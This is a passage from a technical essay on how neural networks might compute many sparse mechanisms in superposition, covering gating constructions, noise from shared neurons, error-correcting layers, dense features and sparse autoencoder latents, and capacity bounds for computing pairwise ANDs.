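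With one active mechanism, no idle gate exceeds its threshold after the first layer. With two, an idle gate exceeds its threshold if its mechanism collides with both active ones. The chance of each collision is about 13%, so this should happen to roughly ten of the 555 idle mechanisms. With three active mechanisms, the same estimate gives about 27. This helps explain why the results worsened so quickly between one active mechanism and three.

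Errors below the threshold can also do harm. About 13 mechanisms use each large neuron, and their errors add up there before the ReLU is applied, so together they can switch the neuron on even if none of them could alone.

The measurements are consistent with this explanation. For idle gates, the error formulas failed in particularly early layers. Active gates stayed exactly right at first because their two neurons received equal noise, which the subtraction removed. In deeper layers, noise from the rest of the network disturbed them too. The rotated vectors weren't protected in this way even in active mechanisms, because a mechanism that transmits a continuous signal also transmits small errors in it.

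Larger groups would make each collision weaker. With groups of 11, it would take three collisions to cross the threshold. Linsefors and Bushnaq's upper limit on group size is 11 for this network, but their method of assigning neurons produced groups of only six. A commenter on *rotations in superposition* proposed giving each mechanism several copies of its gate instead. The author agreed that it might be better to use more neurons for gates and fewer for the rotated vectors.

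A wider network would help most. A network with 1,000 neurons can't use superposition and still meet the author's condition for the theory to work, which is that T(d/D)² stays below 0.004. If the condition carries over to a layer of 3,072 neurons, as in the smallest GPT-2 model, that layer could hold about 2,360 mechanisms of width four, roughly three times as many as would fit if each had its own neurons.

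### Three claims about sparsity

Linsefors and Bushnaq predict that few mechanisms are active on each input, which follows from the way noise adds up in their design. They also predict, more tentatively, that each mechanism uses few of the network's neurons. They do not predict in general that few neurons are on at a time, a claim that is easy to confuse with the other two.

Their design keeps most neurons off because it relies on the flat part of a single ReLU. But a network could instead use the upper flat part of the two-neuron function. Suppose x = 2 when a mechanism is idle. Its two neurons then output 2 and 1, and the difference stays at 1 when x varies a little, so the mechanism transmits no noise to anything that reads the difference, even though both neurons are on. GPT-2 has 20% of its neurons on at a time, but the share of its mechanisms that are active could therefore be much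 smaller.

Any mechanism that reads only one of the two neurons would still receive the noise. Linsefors and Bushnaq would avoid this by treating each pair as a single unit, so that any mechanism that uses one neuron also uses the other. This uses more neurons per unit, but the units might suit some computations better, and a mechanism would then need fewer of them.

The reason to predict that each mechanism uses few neurons is different. A neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. This reason applies only if the incoming activations are noisy, and they may not be in a network with one computing layer.

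Experiments with one-layer networks fit that explanation. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained small networks with a single ReLU layer to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The inputs were not in superposition, so they contained no interference. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an earlier post on the same kind of network, reports that every neuron in the trained model was useful for computing every output.

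Linsefors also trained one-layer networks, whose mechanisms were confined to a few neurons only after Linsefors added noise to the inputs. This supports the prediction, but Linsefors describes the work as unfinished. The training minimised squared error, which Linsefors thinks is probably the wrong measure for encouraging superposition, because it lets a network put two mechanisms on exactly the same neurons without separating them.

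### Layers that only remove noise

A gate suppresses noise while the network computes. The alternative is to add layers that only suppress noise. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates between layers that compute ANDs of on/off features and layers that correct errors.

A correction layer first reads every feature and writes it to its own random set of neurons, as +1 on some and −1 on others. If no feature is on, a neuron should hold 0. If one is on, it should hold 1 or −1, and two can bring it to 2 or −2. The layer then rounds the values with a staircase function, built from ReLUs. Each step has the form

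3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)),

which is 0 up to 1/3 and 1 from 2/3 onwards. A value of 1.2 becomes exactly 1. A value of 1.4 is too far from a whole number for complete correction, but it still moves closer, to 1.2.

Each neuron serves many features, and the random signs make the errors in reading them mostly cancel. Rounding then removes the accumulated noise. Active features still interfere where their sets of neurons overlap, but the size of this new interference doesn't depend on how many layers came before. So the network can be very deep without its errors growing from layer to layer.

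The correction doubles the number of layers. The number of features that such a network can process per layer grows roughly as D^1.5, more slowly than the D² of the later formula for small mechanisms. Like any such clean-up, the correction also requires the correct values to come from a fixed set. A rounding function cannot distinguish a correct stored angle of 37 degrees from a 36 that was distorted to 37.

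This kind of correction also depends on feature sparsity. The staircase ends at 2 and −2, so it gives a wrong value when three or more active features on the same neuron add up to more than 2 or less than −2. The proof requires fewer active features than the cube root of the network's width, which is ten for a width of 1,000. Hänni and colleagues point out that some features in real networks may be dense, and consider it an open question whether even a significant share of features are sparse. A gated mechanism doesn't need the features it reads to be sparse, although the network still has to store them.

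Some evidence suggests that language models suppress noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, slightly changed the activations in early layers of six models and found little effect in later layers. Changes along a likely feature direction had more effect than equally large changes along a mixture of two such directions, as one would expect if the models preserve features and suppress the rest. These results don't show whether gates, correction layers or something else is responsible. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found sparse codes in a small trained network, but leaves open whether deeper networks learn anything like correction layers.

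Layer normalisation and softmax might also help, though Linsefors and Bushnaq have not tested either. Layer normalisation mostly scales signal and noise together, so it would need a threshold elsewhere to separate them.

Softmax, which attention layers use to turn scores into weights that add up to 1, is more promising because it makes each item's weight proportional to the exponential of its score. An item with a score of 0 gets less than 1% of the weight next to one with a score of 5. But softmax never sets a weight to exactly zero, so the weights of idle items can add up. If 1,000 items have a score of 0 and one has a score of 5, the 1,000 idle items together get 87% of the weight.

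### A construction with no noise at all

A network can avoid interference altogether when only one mechanism is active at a time. *Ping pong computation in superposition* divides a layer of D neurons into D/d blocks of d neurons each and gives every mechanism an address made of two blocks, i and j. The input consists of the mechanism's starting activations, in block i, and its address, in some extra neurons.

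In the next layer, the address adds a large negative bias to every block except j. The weights from block i to block j compute the first step of the mechanism, and the result appears in block j. The following layer does the same from j to i, and the activations keep alternating between the two blocks until the computation is complete.

A layer of D neurons in blocks of d has D²/d² possible addresses. With 1,024 neurons in blocks of eight, there are 128 blocks and 16,384 mechanisms, which would need 131,072 neurons per layer if they shared none. The extra neurons for the address bring the width to 1,159, and the network needs two more layers than the mechanisms have. The author tested a slightly wider version, with 1,280 neurons, on 16,384 random mechanisms. The test covered one layer at a time, which is enough because each layer's output has the same format as its input.

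Many of the idle mechanisms in this design receive a full-strength input. All 128 mechanisms whose address starts with block i read the same activations, and 127 of them have to stay off. The negative bias keeps them off by closing the blocks they write to. The other idle mechanisms read blocks that hold only zeros. No signal gets through the idle mechanisms, so the depth of the network doesn't matter.

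The design fails when two mechanisms are active. If one uses blocks i and j and the other uses k and l, then i and k both hold inputs, and j and l are both open. Block j receives the intended result from i, but also an unwanted one from k, through the weights of an idle mechanism with the address (k, j). The bias can close a block but can't select which inputs an open block accepts. The author acknowledges that the construction doesn't directly extend to several active mechanisms, but hopes its way of controlling errors will still be useful.

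A commenter on *Ping pong computation in superposition* raised a more basic objection: the set-up lets the designer choose how to encode each mechanism's input, so the encoding could include the mechanism's weights. A general-purpose network could then read those weights and run the mechanism, and the number of mechanisms would no longer be limited by what the network itself stores. The author agreed that this was a good argument against the set-up. Allowing only mechanisms that are very deep relative to the network's width would partly prevent the trick, but the author called that a "hacky fix".

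## Dense features read by rarely used mechanisms

A gate can keep a mechanism off while its inputs are at full strength, so the features a mechanism reads don't have to be rare themselves. Lucius Bushnaq has described how a language model might use this, with an example about animals.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

The model in the example has a feature for each of 1,000 animals, such as "elephant", "giraffe" and "parrot". These features are sparse, because most texts mention few animals or none. Their directions lie in the same 50-dimensional subspace of the activation space, which also contains a direction for each of 50 attributes, such as size, furriness and tail length. The attribute directions span this subspace, so every animal's direction is a weighted sum of them. The weights describe the animal, so an elephant has a positive weight for size and a negative one for furriness.

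If the attribute directions are at right angles and each animal's direction has length one, a typical weight is 1/√50, or about 0.14. When a text mentions an elephant and no other animal, the activations are sparse in terms of animals, with only one of the 1,000 animal features on, but dense in terms of attributes, with nearly all 50 non-zero.

The model's mechanisms use both descriptions. Some read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read attributes, for instance to infer that a furry animal in the room may trigger allergies. The size direction may also represent the size of houses and economies, and mechanisms unrelated to animals could then read it too.

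Bushnaq's main point is that no single list of features suits all of these mechanisms. If the list contains the 1,000 animals, a mechanism that reads size has 1,000 small connections, one for each animal, and if it contains the 50 attributes, a mechanism that reads "elephant" has 50. Listing all 1,050 features together doesn't help, because the animals and the attributes each add up to the whole activation vector, so together they add up to twice the vector. Halving every value would fix the total, but then a mechanism that reads "elephant" would seem to take half its input from the elephant feature and half from the 50 attributes. Bushnaq therefore suggests finding the mechanisms in the weights first, and then checking which directions they read.

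### Picking out one animal with a threshold

The elephant mechanism has to stay off when the text mentions a parrot, even though the parrot also makes nearly all of the attributes non-zero. Applying a threshold to the dot product of the activations with the elephant direction is enough. This dot product is 1 for an elephant. For another animal, it is the overlap between the two animals' directions, which is typically about 0.14 for random directions in 50 dimensions. A neuron that computes 2 × ReLU(dot product − 0.5) therefore returns 1 for an elephant and 0 for almost any other animal.

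If the animals' directions were random, only about 46 of the 499,500 pairs would overlap by more than 0.5. More pairs of real animals would, since some animals, such as horses and donkeys, share most of their attributes. The model would have to exaggerate the differences between similar animals or use a higher threshold.

Interference grows with the number of animals in the text. If k animals are present, the reading for an absent animal is the sum of k random overlaps, and this sum is typically about √(k/50) in size.

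| Animals present | Typical reading for an absent animal | Absent animals above the threshold, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 130 |

With ten animals present, the threshold would also miss about one in eight of them. So the example works only if animals rarely appear together. The attributes don't have to be sparse, and their values can be non-zero on every input that mentions an animal.

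### Reading a dense feature through a gate

A threshold can detect an extreme value of a dense feature, such as an elephant's size, but it can't pass on ordinary values. A mechanism that works out whether an animal fits through a door needs a gate that passes on the animal's size, whether large or small, when the text has a door in it and blocks that information otherwise.

The gate in *rotations in superposition* extends easily to this case. As an illustration, let x be a list of dense features, w the weights with which a mechanism reads them, and g a gate that is 0 or 1. Let M be a number at least as large as |w·x| ever gets. The mechanism computes

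ReLU(w·x + 2Mg − M) − Mg.

For the same reason as in the rotation test, the result is w·x if g = 1 and 0 if g = 0. Both results are exact, no matter how many features in x are non-zero or how often they are.

For example, suppose a mechanism reads size with a weight of 2 and furriness with a weight of −1, and both features lie between −1 and 1. Then |w·x| can't exceed 3, so M = 3 is enough. For a size of 0.9 and a furriness of 0.4, w·x is 1.4. With the gate on, the mechanism returns 4.4 − 3 = 1.4. With the gate off, the ReLU receives −1.6 and returns 0.

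M also multiplies errors in the gate. In the example, a gate of 0.1 instead of 0 changes the output from 0 to −0.3. This error can be larger when a mechanism reads many features. If it reads 50 attributes between −1 and 1, each with a weight of about 0.14, |w·x| can reach 7.1, although its typical size is only about 0.6 if the attributes are independent and evenly spread. With M = 7.1, a gate error of 0.1 would change the output by 0.7, which is more than the typical size of w·x. Setting M to 3 would reduce that error to 0.3, and w·x would exceed 3 on fewer than one input in a million. A network that can tolerate rare failures therefore does better with a smaller M.

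Sharing neurons between mechanisms causes a more serious difficulty. The formula is exact if no other mechanism uses the same neurons. In a shared neuron, the weights of idle mechanisms also multiply x, and if an active mechanism has turned the neuron on, the neuron's output includes their readings.

The earlier example had 500 mechanisms of width four in a layer of 1,000 neurons, with groups of six neurons and 12 mechanisms on each neuron. Suppose all 500 read dense features at full strength, but only one gate is on. Each reading of the active mechanism picks up stray readings from 66 idle mechanisms, each at a sixth of its strength. If their signs are random, the noise is √66/6, or about 1.35 times a typical reading. In general it is about √(Td/D), which is more than 1 whenever the combined width of the mechanisms exceeds the number of neurons in the layer. Closing the gates of the idle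 mechanisms doesn't help, because the noise enters through neurons that the active mechanism needs.

The network can avoid this by applying the gates before the mechanisms start to share neurons. A layer of 10,000 neurons has room for 200 separate copies of the 50 attributes, each with its own gate. When only one gate is on, one copy holds the attributes and the other 199 are zero. The ping-pong construction can then send that copy to any of 200 blocks in the next layer, using different weights for each route. This gives 200 × 200 = 40,000 mechanisms, compared with 200 if each had its own neurons, and all of them can use attributes that are never zero. However, the ping-pong construction works for only one active mechanism at a time, so it doesn't show how many mechanisms could read dense features if several had to run at once.

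### What dense features cost

Dense features interfere on almost every input if they overlap, so each needs nearly its own dimension. If n independent features of equal size are always on and the layer has m dimensions, a linear read-out loses at least a fraction 1 − m/n of their variance. With 2,000 such features in 1,000 dimensions, it loses at least half.

So the number of dense features can grow only in proportion to the layer's width, while the number of mechanisms can grow with the width squared. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, the formula in *Circuits in Superposition 2* gave 250,000 mechanisms with five active. The same layer could hold at most about 10,000 dense features, which would leave no room for anything else. Five hundred dense features would take up 5% of the layer.

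In Bushnaq's example, the attributes need 50 dimensions because they are dense, and the 1,000 animals fit into the same 50.

### What happens if the attributes vary freely

David Chanin, another interpretability researcher, objected that the example has no real elephant feature. If an elephant is only a sum of attributes, the model can't represent an elephant with arbitrary attributes. A small, furry, pink elephant without a trunk would have the same activations as a small, furry, pink rabbit without a trunk. Chanin would expect a real elephant feature to have its own label direction, which stays the same whatever the attributes are. Otherwise the attributes are the basic units, and "elephant" is just a name for a common combination of them.

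This objection is partly right. Suppose an elephant's 50 attributes all have the same strength and differ only in sign. Reversing one of them lowers the elephant reading by 2/50, or 0.04. The reading is still above the threshold after 12 reversals, at 0.52, but falls below it after 13, at 0.48. If the signs were random, about 25 would be wrong and the average reading would be zero. The read-out therefore works for an unusual elephant but fails if the attributes vary freely.

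Bushnaq replied that the model can still represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. The two interfere by about 0.14, because an elephant already has a value for size. A mechanism that stores facts about tiny elephants could read the sum of the two directions. If tiny elephants were important enough, the model could also treat them as a separate animal with its own direction. A model with random feature directions is also limited in how many features it can combine. Bushnaq estimates that it could add only about √50, or seven, attributes at once, and fewer if the network also has to compute with them.

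Another objection was that later training could leave old and new mechanisms without a shared elephant feature. If a model learns the Scrabble score of each animal's name, new mechanisms may read an elephant direction that includes the score, while old ones still read the direction without it. Bushnaq answered that the same could happen in any model whose feature directions shift during training, and that a good interpretability method should show two mechanisms reading two slightly different directions.

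Bushnaq also offered a version of the example closer to what Chanin had in mind. The animals lie in 100 dimensions instead of 50. Half of these hold the attributes, and in the other half each animal has a random direction that can serve as its label. A mechanism could then detect an elephant from its label alone, whatever values its attributes take. It could also use the label as a gate, reading the elephant's size only when the label is present. The labels in this version are sparse features in the ordinary sense.

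### Is mechanism sparsity just feature sparsity?

In every version of the example, the animal, its label or the gate is rare. One could also define, for each mechanism, a yes-or-no feature that is on when the mechanism is active. If few mechanisms are active, few of these features are on, so mechanism sparsity might seem to be the same as feature sparsity.

That is partly true, but such a feature doesn't have to exist in the activations that the mechanism reads. Suppose that two independent features are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a mechanism computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.8). Its output is positive on only 2% of inputs. The two features and any weighted sum of them are almost never zero, so the rare variable first appears in the output of the ReLU.

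The sparsity of the mechanisms' outputs may also disappear immediately. If 1,000 such mechanisms add their results to the same feature, about 20 of them contribute on an average input, and the feature is almost always non-zero. A search for sparse directions in the activations before or after these mechanisms could then miss all of them.

Feature sparsity and mechanism sparsity also lead to different predictions about noise. Suppose that all 50 attributes are non-zero and that the gates come before any shared neurons. By the formula for typical errors, the noise is about seven times as large with 50 active mechanisms as with one, even though the number of non-zero attributes is the same. Many mechanisms can also be active when few features are, because a single sparse feature such as "chess game" can set off many computations.

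In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed defining a network's features as the properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms. Under that definition, mechanism sparsity is a kind of feature sparsity. But researchers would then have to find the mechanisms before identifying the features, which reverses the usual order.

They argue that this definition avoids problems with earlier ones. If any function of the input could be a feature, "cat or car" would qualify as well as "cat". A mechanism that detects both cats and cars would be more complicated and active more often than one that detects only cats, so a search for simple, rarely active mechanisms should find separate ones for cats and cars. The definition also doesn't require that people understand the feature.

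Decomposing the weights also limits how finely one can divide features. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A method that describes the layer through sparse features can keep adding narrower ones, because each is on less often. One can't keep adding pieces of the weights in the same way, because they have to add up to the original matrix. Braun and colleagues expect their method to leave such a matrix in one piece.

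Under this definition, size isn't a feature if no mechanism switches on because of it, even though many mechanisms may use it. The network still represents it as a variable, so it is a feature in the sense used so far. Braun and colleagues allow for this, since a mechanism in their account can work on several dimensions at once and on inputs that aren't sparse.

### Dense directions in language models

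Researchers have mostly looked for features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. They use only a few of these directions, called latents, at a time. Although the training favours sparsity, some latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. For a long time it was unclear whether these dense latents represented anything in the model or were a side effect of the method.

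In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed that the density of some latents in Gemma-2-2B comes from the model's activations rather than from the autoencoder's training. They took the dense latents of an autoencoder trained on one of the model's last layers, removed the part of the activation space that these latents span, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the part spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again. They got the same result with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

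Most of the densest latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents for a variable that can be positive or negative. The frequency of a single latent can therefore understate how dense the variable is. If each member of a pair is on for 40% of tokens and they are never on together, the model uses that direction on 80% of tokens.

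Sun and colleagues worked out what some of these latents do:

- **Position.** Some follow the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence.
- **Next letter.** In the layer tested above, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter. They make up 20% of the dense latents there.
- **Confidence.** Another 40% of the dense latents in that layer lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing some of these directions from the model's activations changed the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are, far more than removing randomly chosen ones. The effect shrank when the researchers held the layer normalisation fixed, so the model seems to use these directions to adjust its confidence through the normalisation.
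- **Current topic.** Some pairs in the middle layers seem to follow whichever of two topics a passage is about, but the topics change from one text to the next. In one text a pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.

To test the topic latents, Sun and colleagues pushed the activations towards one member of a pair and let the model continue the text. Another language model then judged which member's topic the continuation matched. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its examples of the topics came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. The researchers suggest that these directions may work like registers, which hold different content in different contexts, but they can't rule out that the directions have a general meaning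 that is hard to put into words.

The dense directions are few enough to fit the limit on width. If 21 latents are 20% of the layer's dense latents, the layer has about 105 of them. Even if none formed pairs, they would take up less than 5% of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

A research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports dense features in a transcoder, a dictionary that imitates what a model's layers compute instead of reconstructing its activations as an autoencoder does. Of the ten densest features among 30 million, six had plausible interpretations, such as commas, new lines and places where a sentence might end. The authors found these dense features a little surprising, because such a large dictionary could have split them into many sparser ones. Unlike the autoencoders' dense latents, they did not form opposite pairs.

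Some dense latents may still be misleading. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of those they found, and suspect that some are mixtures of sparse features. The chosen level of sparsity can also cause errors. In a toy model with 11 active features per input, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that an autoencoder that could use 11 latents at a time learned the true features exactly. With only five, it mixed correlated features, and the latents for the most frequent features were affected most. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes cases where autoencoders split a feature and miss the direction that the model's computation depends on, much as we would expect from Bushnaq's argument.

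A more recent problem affects tests that remove a latent and measure the damage. In many models, a few extremely large activations put most of the variance along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that each training run rebuilds this direction from a different set of latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run.

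The damage can come from how these latents fit together. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds the vector (2, 0) as (1, 0.5) + (1, −0.5). Removing the first latent leaves (1, −0.5), which contains a sideways error that was not in the original activations. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the most important latents, and this caused 88% to 100% of the damage. A latent can therefore seem essential without representing anything the model uses.

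This weakens the evidence from Gemma-2-2B less than it might seem. The dominant direction is weaker there than in most of the other models studied, and 87% of its 50 most important latents reappeared in other runs. Sun and colleagues also removed the confidence directions from the model's own activations, not from an autoencoder's reconstruction, so broken cancellation between latents can't explain that result.

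So at least one language model has dense directions that affect its output, but it is much less clear which mechanisms read them. A mechanism that runs on every token may well read the confidence directions, in which case both the feature and the mechanism are dense. The topic directions look more like Bushnaq's attributes, because their effect depends on the context, as it would if different mechanisms read them in different texts. The steering experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because it changed the activations without tracing which weights responded.

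## One feature shared by many computations

A single feature can feed hundreds of mechanisms, so the number of active features can be a poor guide to the number of active mechanisms. Computing the AND of every pair of yes/no features is a good test case because every feature takes part in many computations and one can count exactly how many computations are needed.

### Computing every pair with few neurons

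With m features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 features need 499,500 AND gates. The obvious network computes the AND of each pair with its own neuron, as ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1).

In 2024 Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni found a way for the gates to share neurons, which Hänni and colleagues then developed with proofs. Each neuron counts how many features in a small random set are on, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is zero unless at least two of them are on. To read the AND of features i and j, a later layer averages the outputs of all neurons whose sets contain both.

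As an illustration, take 10,000 neurons and put each feature into each neuron's set with a probability of 10%. A neuron then reads about 100 features, and any two features have about 100 neurons in common. With five of the 1,000 features on, the gates fall into three groups:

| Inputs of the gate that are on | Number of gates | Sum in a dedicated neuron, before the ReLU | Average reading from shared neurons |
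|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 1 | 1.3 |
| One | 4,975 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 494,515 | −1 | 0.09 |

The readings in the last column are too high because the sets also contain other active features. For a gate with one active input, that input cancels the −1, and each of the other four active features adds 1 to a tenth of the neurons, so the readings average 0.4. They typically vary by about 0.06, so a threshold of 0.9 separates the ten true gates from the rest. The network uses 10,000 neurons for a computation that would otherwise take 499,500.

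Hänni and colleagues require every reading to be within a small error ε of the correct 0 or 1, which is stricter than requiring a good threshold. In the example, halving the error means halving the probability to 5%, and the network then needs 40,000 neurons to keep 100 for each pair. In general, the width grows with 1/ε². As the number of features m increases, the width grows only with a power of log m, provided that the number of active features stays below a fixed limit. The proof gives log⁸ m, which is about 5 million for 1,000 features, so the guarantee saves neurons only for larger m.

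The limit on active features is essential because with 11 features on instead of five, a gate with one active input would have an average reading of 1.0, the same as a true gate should have.

These figures hold only if the layer receives each feature separately. If the features arrive in superposition, every neuron also picks up interference from the features it reads, and the required width rises to about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors.

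### Which gates are active

When each gate has a dedicated neuron, deleting the neuron of a true gate changes that gate's output from 1 to 0, so the ten true gates are active under the removal test. Deleting any other neuron changes nothing, because its output was already zero. The 4,975 gates with one active input therefore count as idle, although each receives a full-strength signal.

However, the gates differ in how much noise they can absorb. A gate with no active input receives −1 and can absorb noise of up to 1, but a gate with one active input receives 0, the corner of the ReLU, and can absorb none. A steeper neuron, ReLU(2x_i + 2x_j − 3), still returns 1 when both inputs are on but receives −1 when only one is on.

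Because these gates share inputs, they also tend to fail together. Li and colleagues study this in their model with one output unit per pair of features. Each unit adds the readings of its two features. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and an inactive feature reads 0.6 instead of 0. Each of the five gates that pair it with an active feature then has a sum of about 1.6 and fires by mistake. If an active feature reads 1.6 instead of 1, more than half of its 995 gates with inactive partners are likely to fire.

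The average number of errors can therefore be misleading. Li and colleagues find that, when active features are very rare and the threshold is 1.5, the stored vector needs width 16k log m for the expected number of wrong gates to approach zero, where k is the number of active features, but only 8k log m to get every gate right on almost every input. In an extreme case with 1,024⁶⁴ features, all 4,096 simulated inputs produced entirely correct outputs, although the expected number of wrong gates was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Almost all of that expectation came from inputs too rare to appear in the simulation.

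### When one feature is always on

Now suppose that one of the 1,000 features is permanently on. Its gate with feature b computes "1 AND b", which is b, so all 999 of its gates copy their other input.

If five other features are on, the permanent feature raises the number of true gates from 10 to 15, and each of the five new gates just copies its other input. The permanent feature also sends a full-strength signal to the 994 gates whose other input is off, but these are idle by the removal test. So a feature that is always on can feed 999 mechanisms when only five of them are used.

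In the network with shared neurons, the permanent feature belongs to about 1,000 of the 10,000 sets. It cancels the −1 in those neurons, so they respond to any other single feature in their sets instead of only to pairs. When one input is active, this raises the average reading for gates that don't involve the permanent feature from 0.4 to 0.5. Subtracting 2 instead of 1 in the affected neurons corrects this exactly, because the permanent feature is always on.

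The copies are unnecessary if later layers can read the original features. If the copies have to appear in new directions, making them still takes neurons. Adler and Shavit prove that an architecture able to put m features into any chosen order needs at least about √(m log m) neurons, even though it performs no logic on them.

The removal test can overstate how much a network computes when many features are permanent. With 50 permanent features and five others on, 1,485 gates are true. Of these, 1,225 combine two permanent features and always return 1, 250 copy one of the five other features, and only ten compute an AND that depends on both inputs. Setting any of the 1,485 gates to zero changes an output, so the test counts them all as active. Replacing a gate's output with its average over all inputs instead would exclude the 1,225 constant gates.

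The network can't treat a feature that is on half the time as a constant. A gate that combines it with another feature passes the other feature on when the dense feature is on and blocks it when the dense feature is off. If the other feature is independent and on for 0.5% of inputs, the gate is active on only 0.25% of inputs. The gate is rarely active because the other feature is rare, however dense the first one is.

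### Feature influence

Adler and Shavit define an input's feature influence as the number of outputs it can affect. An input can affect an output if flipping the input changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. In the task with all pairs of 1,000 features, every feature has an influence of 999. If a network computes only 10,000 chosen ANDs of the same features, the average influence is 20, because each AND has two inputs.

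Influence counts possible effects, so it doesn't give the number of mechanisms active on a particular input. An AND gate is true only when both of its features are on, so with five features on, a feature with an influence of 999 takes part in at most four true gates.

For a network that computes m′ chosen ANDs with at most two inputs on, Adler and Shavit give these bounds, apart from constant factors:

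| | At least | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | √(m′ log m′) | √m′ × log m′ |
| Parameters | m′ log m′ bits in total | m′ log² m′ parameters, with a constant average number of bits each |

The lower bound on the number of neurons is derived assuming square layers and a constant number of bits per parameter. For a million outputs, the upper bound is about 3.7 times the lower bound, ignoring constant factors.

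Neither bound changes as influence rises, but the design of the network does. With 10,000 outputs, the changes come at influences of 10 and 100, the fourth root and the square root of m′:

| Inputs of the gate | How the network brings them together |
|---|---|
| Both have an influence of at most 10 | Each gate has its own random set of neurons, and both inputs write to it. |
| Both are above 10 | Each input has one random set of neurons, and a later layer reads the gate from the neurons that the two sets share. |
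| One is at most 10, the other between 10 and 100 | The more influential input has a random set, and the other writes to parts of the sets of its partners. |
| One is at most 10, the other above 100 | The more influential input also has its own place in the input encoding. An extra neuron shuts this part of the network down if two such inputs are on. |

The fourth root comes from counting accidental overlaps. When each gate has its own set of about log m′ neurons, an input with influence t writes to about t log m′ neurons. Two such inputs share by chance about (t log m′)² divided by the width, which is t² log m′/√m′ neurons. Once t exceeds the fourth root of m′, these accidental overlaps outnumber the neurons in a genuine gate's set. The design with one set per input avoids the problem because high influence implies few inputs. With 10,000 gates and an average influence above 10, there must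 be fewer than 2,000 inputs. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni used this design for all pairs.

The capacity can stay the same because at most two inputs are on. These form only one pair, so at most one gate is true, whatever the influence. As influence rises, more gates have one active input, and the different designs exist to keep those gates off.

When more than two features are on, the network of Adler and Shavit reduces the problem to one true gate at a time. It contains many pairs of copies of the two-input network, and each feature goes at random to one copy in each pair. A copy with exactly two active features computes their AND, while a copy with more shuts off. With five features on, the chance that a given two end up alone together is 1 in 16 for each pair of copies. Each pair of copies can isolate at most one of the ten true gates, so the network needs at least ten pairs to compute them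 all. Each working copy has at most one active gate, and the network must be wider to handle more active features.

Adler and Shavit consider low influence the most realistic case, but they do not measure influence in real networks.

### A rare feature that switches on many mechanisms

An AND gate stays off unless both its inputs are on. Other mechanisms may need only one input, like those that run whenever the text is a chess game. Suppose 1,000 mechanisms depend on the chess feature in this way, and this feature is on in one text in 1,000.

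A chess text then pushes z, the number of active mechanisms, above its limit. For a layer of 10,000 neurons with 5,000 mechanisms of width four, the formula in *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives typical noise of 6% of the signal when five mechanisms are active and 89% when 1,000 are. At 89%, the worst error among 1,000 readings would be about three times the signal.

On average, the chess feature adds only one active mechanism per text, so a network trained to reduce its average error might perform poorly on chess. If it must perform well on chess, the 1,000 mechanisms can have their own neurons, but that takes 4,000 of the network's 10,000. The network could also run the mechanisms in ten groups of 100, one after another. By the same formula, this lowers the typical noise in each step to 28%, but it requires more layers and some way to control which group runs.

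Counting the 1,000 mechanisms as one large mechanism would reduce z from 1,000 to 1 but raise the width d from 4 to 4,000. The signal that leaks into idle mechanisms depends on zd/D, the share of the layer that the active mechanisms would fill if they had their own neurons, and this share is 40% either way. The limit on z is therefore meaningful only for a given mechanism width.

### When many facts share an answer

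Merging mechanisms helps when the model doesn't need to distinguish their outputs. For example, the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France are both Paris. Suppose 1,000 facts have this answer, each is needed on one input in a million, and no two are needed on the same input. A shared look-up then replaces 1,000 separate mechanisms, each active on one input in a million, with a single mechanism active on one input in 1,000.

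Sharing in this way reduces the total number of mechanisms, T. If an input requires only one of these facts, the number of mechanisms active on it, z, is one with or without sharing. Sharing would also reduce z if several of the facts came up together. The 1,000 chess mechanisms can't be replaced by a shared one because they produce different results.

A shared look-up must still activate only for the right questions. A single neuron could add the features "Eiffel Tower", "location", "France" and "capital", subtract 1, and write "Paris" when the result is positive. It would give the right answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France, but it would also write "Paris" for the location of France. A merged mechanism works only if such mixed combinations are rare, if their answer is also Paris, or if another mechanism corrects the error.

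A network needs parameters to distinguish combinations of features, even when they all lead to the same answer. If the 1,000 facts correspond to arbitrary pairs of 1,000 features, specifying which pairs lead to Paris takes about 10,400 bits. Giving each pair its own output would take about 18,900 bits. Sharing the answer reduces the total by nearly half, but each fact still needs about ten bits. Adler and Shavit use the same count for networks that may return their outputs in any order. They prove that if the network has to compute the ANDs of no more than half of all possible pairs, the number of bits must still grow at least in proportion to the number of ANDs, even when some errors are allowed.

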